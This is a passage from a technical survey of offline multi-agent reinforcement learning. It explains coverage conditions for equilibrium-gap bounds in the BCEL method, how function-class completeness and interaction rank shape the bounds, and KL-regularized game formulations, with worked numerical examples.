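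Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria might be easier to find, since they avoid the hardness of Nash equilibria. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether an efficient offline algorithm for them exists, even for games small enough to count visits, and suggest running a no-regret learning method in each state. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* takes this approach for coarse correlated equilibria in linear Markov games. Like BCEL, it estimates optimistic and pessimistic values and looks for a policy with a small estimated gap. To avoid checking every policy, it treats the choice at each step as a saddle-point problem and solves it with Optimistic Hedge, which repeatedly shifts probability towards actions that have done well. With $m$ players, $H$ steps and $T$ rounds of Optimistic Hedge, the approximation adds an error of order $Hm^2/T$ to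 the gap. The method relies on linear features to compute the optimistic and pessimistic values, so it does not carry over directly to general value-function classes.

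## Which deviations the data must cover under the 2023 bound

The gap that BCEL estimates is valid for any log, but it may be too large to be useful. Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem that limits how large the gap can be. Cui and Du's condition requires the log to cover every unilateral deviation from an equilibrium. Under the newer theorem, poor coverage of a deviation matters only if, given the data, that deviation could still be among the most profitable.

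### The theorem and its proof

The theorem uses two quantities that come from the confidence sets. The interval width of a policy for player $i$ is the distance between its optimistic and pessimistic values, $\Delta_i^\pi=\overline V_i^\pi-\underline V_i^\pi$. The optimistic best response to $\pi$ is the deviation with the highest optimistic value, and the shortfall of any other deviation $\tilde\pi$ is the distance to that maximum:

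$$\sigma_i^\pi(\tilde\pi)=\max_{\pi^\dagger\in\Pi_i^\dagger(\pi)}\overline V_i^{\pi^\dagger}-\overline V_i^{\tilde\pi}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy $\hat\pi$ that BCEL returns satisfies, for every comparator $\pi$ in $\Pi$ at once,

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi)\le\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)+\max_i\Big\{\Delta_i^\pi+\min_{\tilde\pi\in\Pi_i^\dagger(\pi)}\big[\Delta_i^{\tilde\pi}+\sigma_i^\pi(\tilde\pi)\big]\Big\}+\frac{4\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

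The natural comparator is an equilibrium, because its gap is zero. But if the policy class contains no equilibrium, or the logged data covers the equilibrium poorly, another policy may give a tighter bound.

For the proof, suppose first that realizability holds exactly, so that every interval contains the true value. Pick any deviation $\tilde\pi$ by player $i$. The highest optimistic value is $\overline V_i^{\tilde\pi}$ plus the shortfall, so player $i$'s part of the comparator's estimated gap is

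$$\overline V_i^{\tilde\pi}+\sigma_i^\pi(\tilde\pi)-\underline V_i^\pi\ \le\ V_i^{\tilde\pi}(s_0)-V_i^\pi(s_0)+\Delta_i^{\tilde\pi}+\Delta_i^\pi+\sigma_i^\pi(\tilde\pi).$$

The inequality holds because each end of an interval is at most one width away from the true value. The difference of the two true values is at most $\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)$. Since $\tilde\pi$ was arbitrary, we can choose the one that gives the smallest bound, and then take the maximum over players. This bounds $\widehat{\mathrm{Gap}}(\pi)$. Finally,

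$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi)\le\widehat{\mathrm{Gap}}(\hat\pi)\le\widehat{\mathrm{Gap}}(\pi),$$

because the estimated gap is valid and BCEL returns the policy that minimizes it. If realizability holds only approximately, a true value can lie outside its interval by up to $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}}/(1-\gamma)$. The argument compares true values with interval ends four times, which explains the last term of the theorem.

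The proof also shows that, with exact realizability, the estimated gap of $\hat\pi$ is never larger than the theorem's bound. The estimated gap is therefore the better number to report for someone who has the data. The theorem helps explain which logs make the estimated gap small.

### Finding the best substitute

The optimistic best response has a shortfall of zero, so the bound is small if the log covers that response well, even if it covers the other deviations badly. If the log covers the optimistic best response badly, the bound can instead use a better-covered deviation with a slightly lower optimistic value.

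One can say exactly which substitute is best. In the sum of width and shortfall, the optimistic value of $\tilde\pi$ cancels, which leaves the highest optimistic value minus the pessimistic value of $\tilde\pi$. The best choice is therefore the deviation with the highest pessimistic value, and

$$\min_{\tilde\pi}\big[\Delta_i^{\tilde\pi}+\sigma_i^\pi(\tilde\pi)\big]=\max_{\pi^\dagger}\overline V_i^{\pi^\dagger}-\max_{\pi^\dagger}\underline V_i^{\pi^\dagger},$$

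with both maxima over $\Pi_i^\dagger(\pi)$. So the log has to determine how much the best response earns, but it need not determine which deviation that is.

*Rank Without an Oracle* (2026), a paper on choosing payoff models from multi-agent logs, describes this approach as "selective coverage of deviation policies". The selection happens only in the analysis, so BCEL does not select a substitute and the user has nothing to tune.

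The bound for the zero-sum variant of BCEL also omits the comparator's own width, so the duality gap is at most the sum of the two players' trade-off terms at an equilibrium.

### From interval width to coverage

The logging distribution does not appear in the theorem. Proposition 2 in the paper connects the two by bounding the interval width of any policy $\pi$ in the extended class.

Let $\Delta f$ be the difference between the functions with the highest and lowest predictions in the policy's confidence set. Applying the telescoping identity to both functions and subtracting gives

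$$\Delta_i^\pi=\frac1{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,\mathbf a}d^\pi(s,\mathbf a)\,e(s,\mathbf a),\qquad e(s,\mathbf a)=\Delta f(s,\mathbf a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)\,\Delta f(s',\pi).$$

Here $e$ is the difference between the two functions' Bellman errors. The confidence set keeps both errors small under the log, but the sum weights them by the policy's occupancy. We can choose any distribution $d$ to stand in for that occupancy, and account separately for the excess $(d^\pi\setminus d)(s,\mathbf a)=\max\{d^\pi(s,\mathbf a)-d(s,\mathbf a),0\}$. Up to constants, this gives

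$$\Delta_i^\pi\ \lesssim\ \frac1{1-\gamma}\min_d\Big\{\sqrt{\mathscr C(d;d_D,\mathcal F_i,\pi)}\;\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}+\sum_{s,\mathbf a}(d^\pi\setminus d)(s,\mathbf a)\,e(s,\mathbf a)\Big\},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$ is of order $V_{\max}\sqrt{L/n}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}+\varepsilon_{\mathcal F,\mathcal F}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F,\mathcal F}$ measures how far the class is from completeness. Where $d$ exceeds the occupancy, the overshoot adds at most the average size of $e$ under $d$, which the first term already controls.

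The second term, called the off-support term, keeps the bound useful when the log has a small hole. Suppose a deviation in a one-step game leads to a logged joint action 95% of the time and to a missing one 5% of the time. If the class contains all payoff tables, the Bellman-error ratio for $d=d^\pi$ is infinite. But we can let $d$ put all its weight on the logged joint action. With rewards between 0 and 1, the off-support term is then at most 0.05. Holes loosen the bound more in long games, because this term is also multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $e$ as large as $V_{\max}$, a policy that spends 5% of its time in the hole has an off-support term of half of $V_{\max}$.

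### The corollary with $\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}$

The theorem and the width bound together give a simpler guarantee that resembles the earlier ones. Take a Nash equilibrium $\pi^*$ in $\Pi$ as the comparator and the optimistic best response as $\tilde\pi$, and let $d$ be each policy's own occupancy. The comparator's gap, the shortfall and the off-support terms are then all zero. Only the two widths remain, and if $C(\pi^*)$ is at least the Bellman-error ratio of every unilateral deviation from $\pi^*$, then

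$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ \frac{\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}}{1-\gamma}\Big(V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac Ln}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}+\varepsilon_{\mathcal F,\mathcal F}}\Big).$$

The 2023 bound is a learning guarantee under unilateral coverage that uses Bellman-error ratios instead of density ratios. As with PNVI, it has to allow for every deviation because which deviation matters depends on the data. When the assumptions on the class hold exactly, the constants in the proof add up to about 68. With $\gamma=0.9$, $L=30.6$ and $C(\pi^*)=1$, the bound drops below $V_{\max}$ after about 14 million tuples.

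The condition on $C(\pi^*)$ appears to contain a misprint. In both the preprint and the conference version, Zhang and colleagues write $\mathscr C(d^{\pi^\dagger};d_D,\mathcal F_i,\pi^*)$, which measures the Bellman errors of a deviation $\pi^\dagger$ with the operator of $\pi^*$. To apply the width bound to the deviation, we need the deviation's own operator, which gives $\mathscr C(d^{\pi^\dagger};d_D,\mathcal F_i,\pi^\dagger)$.

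The two versions of the ratio can differ greatly. Suppose a start state leads to a second state, where the player picks $a$ under $\pi^*$ and $b$ under the deviation, and the episode then ends. All rewards are zero, $\gamma=0.9$, and the log is split evenly between the start state and action $a$. The class contains one function for each $x$ between 0 and 1, with value $0.9x$ at the start, 0 at $a$ and $x$ at $b$. Under the deviation's operator, every such function has zero error on the log and errs only at $b$, where there is no data. The ratio is therefore infinite, and the deviation's interval runs from 0 to 0.9 however long the log is. Under the operator of $\pi^*$, the same functions have an error of $0.9x$ at the start, which the log covers, and the ratio is only about 0.4. So the printed condition can hold while the interval stays wide. Measuring coverage by density ratios avoids this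 problem, because the largest density ratio bounds both versions.

### A game with three actions each

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the improvement with a one-step zero-sum game. For one choice of the paper's parameters, the table shows player 1's reward for each joint action, with that action's share of the log in brackets.

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.5 (50%) | 0.75 (1%) | 0.75 (1%) |
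| $a_2$ | 0.25 (1%) | 0 (11.5%) | 0 (11.5%) |
| $a_3$ | 0.25 (1%) | 0 (11.5%) | 0 (11.5%) |

The equilibrium is $(a_1,b_1)$ when the row player maximizes and the column player minimizes. The paper assigns the opposite roles, but then either player would gain 0.25 by leaving $(a_1,b_1)$.

Write $p_1=0.5$ for the equilibrium's share and $p_2=0.01$ for the share of each single deviation. Under unilateral coverage the coefficient is $1/p_2=100$, and a gap of $\varepsilon=0.01$ takes about $1/(p_2\varepsilon^2)=10^6$ plays, up to constants and logarithms. The theorem reduces this to

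$$\max\Big\{\frac1{p_2},\ \frac1{p_1\varepsilon^2}\Big\}=\max\{100,\ 20{,}000\}=20{,}000.$$

The log needs only enough plays of the rare deviations to show that they are bad. The optimistic best response to the equilibrium is then the equilibrium action itself, which makes up half the log.

As a numerical example of the trade-off, suppose logged rewards are noisy draws between 0 and 1 with the means in the table. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all nine cells at once with $\delta=0.05$, can stand in for the confidence sets. If all averages and counts equal their expected values, the rounded figures for player 1's options against $b_1$ are as follows.

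| Plays in the log | Action | Interval | Width | Shortfall | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $a_1$ | 0.446 to 0.554 | 0.108 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| 2,000 | $a_2$ or $a_3$ | 0 to 0.634 | 0.634 | 0 | 0.634 |
| 20,000 | $a_1$ | 0.483 to 0.517 | 0.034 | 0 | 0.034 |
| 20,000 | $a_2$ or $a_3$ | 0.129 to 0.371 | 0.243 | 0.146 | 0.388 |

With 2,000 plays, the optimistic best response is $a_2$ or $a_3$, which the log covers poorly. Substituting $a_1$ introduces a shortfall of 0.079 but reduces the width by far more. From about 3,500 plays on, $a_1$ is the optimistic best response. The figures for player 2 are the same by symmetry. Adding the comparator's width gives a bound of 0.30 for the shorter log and 0.07 for the longer one. Using the widest interval among the deviations instead would give 0.74 and 0.28.

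The saving depends on a constant that the formula hides. The rare deviations pay 0.25 less than the equilibrium, so rough estimates are enough to rule them out. If they paid only $g$ less, the requirement would be about

$$\max\Big\{\frac1{p_2(g+\varepsilon)^2},\ \frac1{p_1\varepsilon^2}\Big\}.$$

For $g=0.25$ the first term is about 1,500, so the larger second term sets the requirement. The two terms are about equal at $g=0.06$. For $g=0.01$ the requirement is 250,000 plays, and for $g=0$ it is one million. A log therefore needs many plays of deviations that are nearly as good as the equilibrium, but can contain far fewer of those that are clearly bad.

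### Why this does not contradict the impossibility theorem

The 2023 theorem is consistent with Cui and Du's proof that no algorithm can guarantee a small gap in both the low and the high game when $(a_2,b_1)$ is missing from the log. Suppose again that the log is unlimited and the class contains all payoff tables, so that only the value of $(a_2,b_1)$ is unknown.

In the low game, take the equilibrium $(a_1,b_1)$ as the comparator. Player 1's highest optimistic value is 1, from switching to $a_2$, and the highest pessimistic value is 0.25, from staying. The trade-off term is therefore 0.75, and no amount of data reduces it. The high game's equilibrium, $(a_2,b_2)$, has the same problem with player 2's deviation. The comparator $(a_1,b_2)$ gives a smaller bound. Its true gap is 0.25 in both games, and the other terms vanish because the log covers both of its deviations. The theorem's bound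 is then 0.25, which equals the gap of the pair that BCEL returns.

A missing deviation does less harm when the player could gain little over the known payoffs. In the earlier example where $(a_1,b_1)$ has reward 0.95 and $a_2$ never occurs, player 1's highest optimistic value against $b_1$ is 1 and the highest pessimistic value is 0.95, so the trade-off term is 0.05.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* claims that unilateral coverage is necessary in general-sum games, citing Zhang and colleagues, but they call the condition unavoidable only in the worst case.

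### What one can know in advance

The widths and shortfalls in the theorem depend on the confidence sets, which depend on the data. Xie and colleagues note the same dependence for the off-support term in their single-agent bound. Before seeing the log, we therefore can't use the theorem to determine how much data will be enough. The corollary avoids this problem, but only by returning to a condition on all deviations.

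There is a version in between. Assume exact realizability, and let $W_i^\pi$ be the bound on the width of $\pi$ that follows from Proposition 2 with $d=d^\pi$. It depends on the game, the logging distribution and $n$, but not on the particular dataset. An optimistic value exceeds the true value by at most $W_i^\pi$ and never exceeds $V_{\max}$, while a pessimistic value is at most $W_i^\pi$ too low. With high probability, the trade-off term is therefore at most

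$$\max_{\pi^\dagger}\,\min\big\{V_i^{\pi^\dagger}(s_0)+W_i^{\pi^\dagger},\ V_{\max}\big\}-\max_{\pi^\dagger}\big\{V_i^{\pi^\dagger}(s_0)-W_i^{\pi^\dagger}\big\}.$$

A deviation that earns $g$ less than the best response does not increase this bound as long as its $W$ is at most $g$. Since $W$ grows with the square root of the Bellman-error ratio, a deviation twice as far below the best response can have four times the ratio without increasing the bound. The bound is a learning guarantee, but the learner knows neither the true values nor the ratios. To plan data collection with it, someone would need at least a rough idea of the equilibrium and of which deviations from it are clearly bad.

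## What the choice of function and policy class costs

The user of BCEL chooses the value-function classes and the policy class, and the bounds depend heavily on both. The statistical error grows with the square root of $\ln(|\mathcal F||\Pi^{\text{ext}}|/\delta)$, so it increases with the number of functions, candidate policies and deviations. For an infinite function class, the logarithm of a covering number replaces $\ln|\mathcal F|$, and is of order $d$ for functions that are linear in $d$ features. The bounds also include the realizability error $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ and the completeness error $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F,\mathcal F}$, which do not shrink with more data. Poor coverage and a long horizon multiply these errors. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a Bellman-error ratio of 16, a completeness error with $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathcal F,\mathcal F}}=0.01$ adds 0.4 to the bound on the gap,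 up to constants.

The earlier examples showed that the intervals are still valid but wide when completeness fails, and that they can be narrow and wrong when realizability fails.

### When a larger class gives a wider interval

Adding functions to a class never harms realizability, but it can break completeness, as Che (2025) points out in *A Tutorial*. This happens easily when the same class is used for several policies.

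Suppose the other players' behavior is fixed and one player moves from state A to B to C, where the episode ends. The player chooses $x$ or $y$ in each state, and the only reward is 1 for choosing $x$ in C. With $\gamma=0.9$, always playing $x$ is worth 0.81 at the start, and always playing $y$ is worth 0. The log is unlimited, with 40% of the data in A and 30% each in B and C. The table shows what BCEL computes for three function classes if the threshold is zero and the user adds no slack for misspecification.

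| Functions in the class | Value of always $x$ | Value of always $y$ | Estimated gain from leaving $x$ | Estimated gain from leaving $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only $Q^x$ | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| $Q^x$ and $Q^y$ | 0 to 0.81 | 0 to 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| $Q^x$, $Q^y$ and two more | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

The class with one function is complete for always $x$ but has no good approximation for always $y$, so using it produces a false certificate that a player who always plays $y$ has nothing to gain. Adding $Q^y$ removes the realizability error but makes the class incomplete, because applying the operator for always $x$ to $Q^y$ gives a function outside the class, with value 0 at A and 0.9 at B. On the targets of $Q^y$, the loss of $Q^y$ is $0.3\cdot0.9^2=0.243$ and that of $Q^x$ is $0.4\cdot0.81^2=0.262$. $Q^y$ therefore has a corrected loss of 0 and stays in the confidence set for always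 $x$.

The two additional functions in the last row are the values of playing one policy for one step and the other afterwards. These plans are not of interest in themselves, but adding their values makes the class complete for both policies and all the estimates exact. Completing the class takes only two functions here, but it can take an enormous number in larger problems.

### Realizability without completeness

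Good coverage cannot make up for a lack of completeness. Chen and Jiang conjectured this, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) confirms it with an impossibility theorem. In the paper's main example, a class of just two functions contains every policy's Q-function, and the log's concentrability coefficient is at most 16 for every policy. Any algorithm still needs an amount of data that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

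In the example, a single agent chooses once. The first action leads to a known reward. The second leads to a random member of a hidden set of "planted" states. A planted state leads to a state with reward 1 with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise to one with reward 0. The remaining, unplanted states lead with probability $\beta$ to a state Z that the log does not contain, and otherwise to the state with reward 0. No policy can reach the unplanted states, but the log contains them along with the planted ones. There are two versions of the problem:

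| | Planted share | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Share leading to reward 1 | Share leading to Z | Reward at Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action is better | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/3 |
| Second action is better | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1 |

The overall frequencies are the same in both versions, so the learner can tell the versions apart only if the same state appears in the data more than once, for example as the destination of the second action and again as the start of a transition to reward 1. Such repeats are rare when there are many states. The function class does not help either, because planted and unplanted states have the same value within each version.

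Even with a trillion states and $\gamma=0.9$, the explicit bound shows only that 500 tuples are too few to guarantee an expected regret below 0.25 out of a possible 10. But the number of states can be arbitrarily large, so no bound that depends only on coverage, horizon and class size can hold. Foster and colleagues also extend the result to evaluating a given policy, so under these conditions no method can always produce intervals that are both valid and narrow.

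A complete class for this problem would need a separate function for every planted set. With 100 intermediate states, a quarter of them planted, there are about $2.4\cdot10^{23}$ such sets. The logarithm of that number is only 54, but it grows in proportion to the number of states, so with a complete class the statistical error again depends on the number of states.

The log in this example contains states that no policy can reach, and it consists of separate transitions. Whether complete episodes would help depends on what the class can represent. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024) show in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* that complete episodes help if every policy's Q-function is linear in $d$ known features and the log covers all policies. Their learner skips states in which the choice of action hardly matters and adds up the rewards along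 the way, which requires unbroken episodes. The remaining states behave like a linear Markov decision process. The learner needs on the order of $C^4H^7d^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, or $10^{15}/\varepsilon^2$ if $C$, $H$ and $d$ are all 10, and whether a computationally efficient algorithm exists is an open question.

Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in another paper titled *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the data needed to evaluate one policy can grow exponentially with $H$ when the only guarantee about the function class is that it contains that policy's Q-function. This holds even with complete episodes and a concentrability coefficient that grows only like $H^3$. If every function in the class gives two states the same values, and either state rarely appears twice in the log, a learner can do no better than pool them. The amount of data needed then depends on coverage in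 the pooled model, which can be exponentially worse than in the original.

A third shortcut is to represent only the optimal Q-function instead of every policy's. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) shows that this can fail even if the class is complete and the log covers the best policy. In its example, two first actions lead to different groups of states, and their average rewards differ by only $\Delta$. The optimal value is 1 in both groups. The logged action achieves it in one group but earns 0 in the other, where one of two actions that never appear in the log earns 1 and the other earns $-2$. Until the learner knows which first action leads where, it loses about 1/2, however small $\Delta$ is. A class of four functions satisfies all the assumptions, so the difficulty is in finding a safe policy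 rather than in estimating the optimal Q-function. BCEL avoids this because its class must represent the Q-function of every policy it evaluates.

*The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the earlier impossibility results as a reason to assume completeness. Most work on games still assumes it, including *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026).

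### Counting parameters

A table with one entry for every state and joint action is realizable and complete for every policy, but it is large. In a game with 100 states and five players who have four actions each, the table has 102,400 entries. If each entry can take 100 different values, enough to approximate any number between 0 and $V_{\max}$ to within about half a percent of $V_{\max}$, there are $100^{102{,}400}$ possible tables.

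| What one player's value depends on | Entries | $\ln\lvert\mathcal F_i\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|
| State and all five actions | 102,400 | 472,000 |
| State, and own action paired with one other player's at a time | 6,400 | 29,500 |
| State only | 100 | 461 |

The second row has $100\cdot4\cdot16$ entries because there are four other players and 16 action pairs with each. For the same statistical error, the required data are proportional to the logarithm, so the full table needs about 16 times as much data as the pairwise one. With ten players, the three counts would be about 105 million, 14,400 and 100.

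The size of the policy class also affects the bound. The five-player game has $4^{500}$ deterministic joint policies, and the logarithm of that number is 693, already larger than the logarithm for the state-only table. If players randomize independently, a joint policy has $100\cdot5\cdot3=1{,}500$ free probabilities. If their actions can be correlated in any way, it has $100\cdot1{,}023=102{,}300$. A small value-function class therefore helps little when the search for a correlated equilibrium covers all joint policies. For a correlated equilibrium, the deviations also include rules for changing recommended actions, and allowing all such rules adds $\ln(4^{400})\approx555$.

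### Values of states instead of joint actions

Zhang and colleagues give a variant of BCEL that estimates state values. Each player's class $\mathcal G_i$ contains functions of the state alone. The difficulty is that the logged actions come from the logging policy $d_A(\mathbf a\mid s)$ and not from the policy $\pi$ under evaluation. With Q-functions this does not matter, because they take the logged action as an input. A state value averages over the actions of $\pi$, so the variant reweights the log:

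$$\mathcal L_i(g',g,\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{(s,\mathbf a,\mathbf r,s')\in\mathcal D}\frac{\pi(\mathbf a\mid s)}{d_A(\mathbf a\mid s)}\big(g'(s)-r_i-\gamma g(s')\big)^2.$$

In the rest of the algorithm, only the threshold changes. Computing the weights requires the logging policy. A platform that randomized by computer may have recorded the probabilities, but they are usually unknown for a log of human play.

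The weights also add noise. The statistical part of the threshold is multiplied by

$$C_A(\pi)=\max_{s,\mathbf a}\frac{\pi(\mathbf a\mid s)}{d_A(\mathbf a\mid s)},$$

which can grow exponentially with the number of players. It is 1,024 for a deterministic joint policy when the five players choose uniformly in the log, as in the earlier coverage example. Only one tuple in 1,024 then has a positive weight, so a million tuples contain about 977 useful ones. If $\pi$ also mixes evenly, the factor is 1, and it is 4 when one player deviates to a fixed action. The corollary in Zhang and colleagues contains only the equilibrium's factor, but their width bound for a deviation uses that deviation's own factor, so the largest of these should count.

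The version with the full table has the same drawback. Its threshold has no such factor, but its coverage coefficient is also 1,024 in the uniform example. The state-value variant therefore saves data compared with a full table. For games with few enough states to list, Zhang and colleagues find that its rate is better than that of Cui and Du's strategy-wise algorithm by a factor of $\sqrt S$ and worse by a factor of $\sqrt H$, if one equates $H$ with $1/(1-\gamma)$.

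However, measuring coverage separately for states and actions can make it look much worse than measuring it jointly. Suppose a policy spends half its time in each of two states and always takes one particular joint action in each. In the log, the first state has a share of 90% and its action is chosen there 10% of the time, while the second state has a share of 10% and its action is chosen there 90% of the time. Each state-action pair makes up 9% of the log, so the joint density ratio is $0.5/0.09\approx5.6$. The largest separate ratios are 5 for states and 10 for actions, and their product is 50. The variant also cannot benefit from similarities between actions, as a Q-function class with the right structure can, because $C_A$ is a density ratio.

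### Interaction rank

*Exploiting Structure in Offline Multi-Agent RL* (Zhan, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2024) studies one such structure. A function $f(x,y_1,\dots,y_W)$ has interaction rank $K$ if it is a sum of terms that each depend on $x$ and at most $K-1$ of the other inputs. In a game, $x$ contains the player's own action and the public context, and $y_j$ is the action of another player $j$. A reward of rank 1 does not depend on the other players' actions. Rank 2 allows pairwise interactions, as in the 6,400-entry table. A game in which each player's reward is a sum of payoffs from separate two-player games has rank 2. Every two-player game has at most rank 2, so the concept is only useful with three or more players.

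Low rank limits the harm from using a model on actions that the log rarely contains. Suppose a model has a mean squared error of $\epsilon$ on the log, and a new distribution makes any single player's action at most $C$ times as likely. With $N$ players, the error of an unrestricted model can grow to $C^N\epsilon$. For rank $K$, Zhan and colleagues prove that it is at most of order

$$(2W)^{2(K-1)}\,C^K\epsilon,\qquad W=N-1.$$

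The number of players is no longer in the exponent of $C$. For rank 2, a short argument gives an even smaller factor. The difference between the model and the true reward is a sum of $N$ terms, one that depends only on $x$ and one for each other player. We can shift constants between them so that, for each $x$, the term for player $j$ averages to zero over that player's logged actions. If the players acted independently in the log, the terms are then uncorrelated, and their mean squares add to $\epsilon$. Each term involves the actions of at most two players, so its mean square grows by a factor of at most $C^2$ under the new distribution. The square of a sum of $N$ terms is at most $N$ times the sum of their squares, so the new error is at most $NC^2\epsilon$.

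| Players | Unrestricted, $C=4$ | Rank 2, general theorem | Rank 2, direct argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 80 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 5,184 | 160 |
| 50 | $1.3\cdot10^{30}$ | 153,664 | 800 |

With five players, the general theorem gives no improvement, even before accounting for its unstated constant, but with fifty the improvement is very large. Both arguments require the players' logged actions to be independent given the context. If two players always coordinated, it would be impossible to tell from the log which of them affected the reward.

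Zhan and colleagues use low rank in an algorithm that runs efficiently, unlike BCEL. It fits reward and transition models to the log. Each player then repeatedly shifts probability towards actions with high estimated value, with a penalty for moving away from the logging policy. The average of the resulting joint policies is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. For games with several steps, the theorem requires that each player's own state depend only on that player's actions and the context. Apart from logarithms, the number of samples it requires is of order

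$$\frac{C_{\text{act}}^{3K+2}\,C_{\text{state}}^{K}\,H^{6K+2}\,(2N^2)^{K-1}}{\varepsilon^{3K+2}},$$

where $C_{\text{act}}$ and $C_{\text{state}}$ measure how well the log covers each player's own actions and states. For fixed $K$ this is polynomial in the number of players. But for rank 2 it grows like $1/\varepsilon^8$, so halving the gap takes 256 times as much data, compared with four times for BCEL. One could also give BCEL a class of low rank. In one-step games, Zhan and colleagues note, its coverage coefficient would then grow like $C_{\text{act}}^K$ and its bound would keep the faster rate, but the computation would remain intractable.

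Their experiments use a one-step game with 50 players who each choose a number $a_i$ between −1 and 1. Player $i$'s reward is the rank-2 function $a_i\sum_j a_j/\sqrt{50}$ plus noise. The logged actions are uniformly random. They train neural networks of rank 1, rank 2 and unrestricted rank to predict the rewards, then optimize each player's policy against the predictions. Over ten trials, the rank-2 model gives the smallest equilibrium gap by a clear margin, and the rank-1 model gives the largest.

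Rank 1 fails because the other players' actions average to zero in the log, so the best rank-1 prediction is $a_i^2/\sqrt{50}$, which is the same for 1 and −1. Players who follow it have no reason to choose the same action. If 30 players choose 1 and 20 choose −1, a player in the minority gets $-10/\sqrt{50}$ and would get $12/\sqrt{50}$ by switching. The model correctly predicts the average reward in the log for every action but mispredicts the gain from deviating.

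In a second game, where the reward is $a_i^2$ plus noise, ranks 1 and 2 both do well and the unrestricted model does worse. Zhan and colleagues recommend the smallest rank that can represent the true reward. They knew that rank in their experiments, whereas *Rank Without an Oracle* tries to choose it from the log.

### Missing deviations

A small policy class lowers the statistical error, but it can also leave out profitable deviations. BCEL bounds only the in-class gap, which counts only deviations to policies in the class. For example, suppose each player's class in rock-paper-scissors contains only "always rock" and "always scissors". If both play rock, the in-class gap is 0 because switching to scissors loses. Yet a player who switched to paper, which is outside the class, would gain 1.

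More data cannot reveal this, because the estimate correctly measures only the gap for deviations within the class. The user has to supply $\varepsilon_\Pi$, the slack for deviations outside the class, which is 1 in this example. Zhang and colleagues call the assumption that bounds this slack strategy completeness. They argue that the in-class gap is still reasonable if the players are limited to the class, for instance because they all run the same kind of software. It is much less reassuring if an opponent might use a different or larger model.

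A policy class can also be too small to contain an equilibrium. If it contains all three pure strategies but no mixtures, every pair of policies in it has a gap of at least 1.

The candidates and the deviations need not come from the same class, however. A deterministic best response always exists, so the deviations only need to include all deterministic policies. In the game with 100 states, five players and four actions, each player has $4^{100}$ such policies. For a single candidate, the logarithm of the number of policies is then only about 140, and $\varepsilon_\Pi$ is zero for Nash and coarse correlated equilibria. The harder requirement is that the value-function class must now represent the Q-functions of all these deviations, which the full table does but a smaller class may not. Cui and Du's surrogate doesn't require a list of deviations, but it relies on visit counts.

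## Bounds for games regularized towards a reference policy (2026)

The methods described so far use lower and upper confidence bounds to guard against estimation errors. Several papers from 2026 instead change the game by penalizing each player for moving away from a known reference policy. They prove that reward estimates without confidence bounds then give a gap that shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. But this is the gap in the changed game, and a small value does not necessarily mean that the gap in the original game is small.

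### The regularized value and its gap

Most of these papers study one-step games in which all players see a random context $x$, act once and receive rewards between 0 and 1. Each player $i$ has a fixed reference policy $\pi_i^{\text{ref}}$. The regularized value of a joint policy $\pi$ is

$$V_i^\pi(x)=\mathbb E_{\mathbf a\sim\pi}\big[r_i(x,\mathbf a)\big]-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi_i^{\text{ref}}\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

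The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between distributions $p$ and $q$ is zero if they are equal and infinite if $p$ gives positive probability to an action that has zero probability under $q$. Developers who tune language models often use a KL penalty to keep the tuned model close to the original. As $\eta$ grows, the penalty vanishes and the game approaches the ordinary game. The regularized gap is the most each player can gain in regularized value by deviating, averaged over contexts and summed over players.

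Against fixed opponents, let $q(a)$ be the expected reward of a player's action $a$. The regularized best response plays $a$ with probability proportional to $\pi_i^{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\eta q(a)}$, and its value is

$$W(q)=\frac1\eta\log\sum_a\pi_i^{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\eta q(a)}.$$

A player in a regularized equilibrium therefore uses every action that the reference uses, including bad ones. In the low game from the discussion of coverage, the ordinary equilibrium is the pure pair $(a_1,b_1)$. With a uniform reference and $\eta=2$, the regularized equilibrium plays $a_1$ only 55% of the time and $b_1$ 72% of the time. Its regularized gap is zero, but its ordinary gap is 0.18. The ordinary gap falls to 0.036 at $\eta=10$ and 0.002 at $\eta=23$.

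### How the first-order errors cancel

*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* proposes the algorithm GANE (General-sum Anchored Nash Equilibrium). GANE fits each player's reward function to the logged data by least squares, then computes a regularized Nash equilibrium $\hat\pi$ of the estimated game. It uses no bonus or confidence set.

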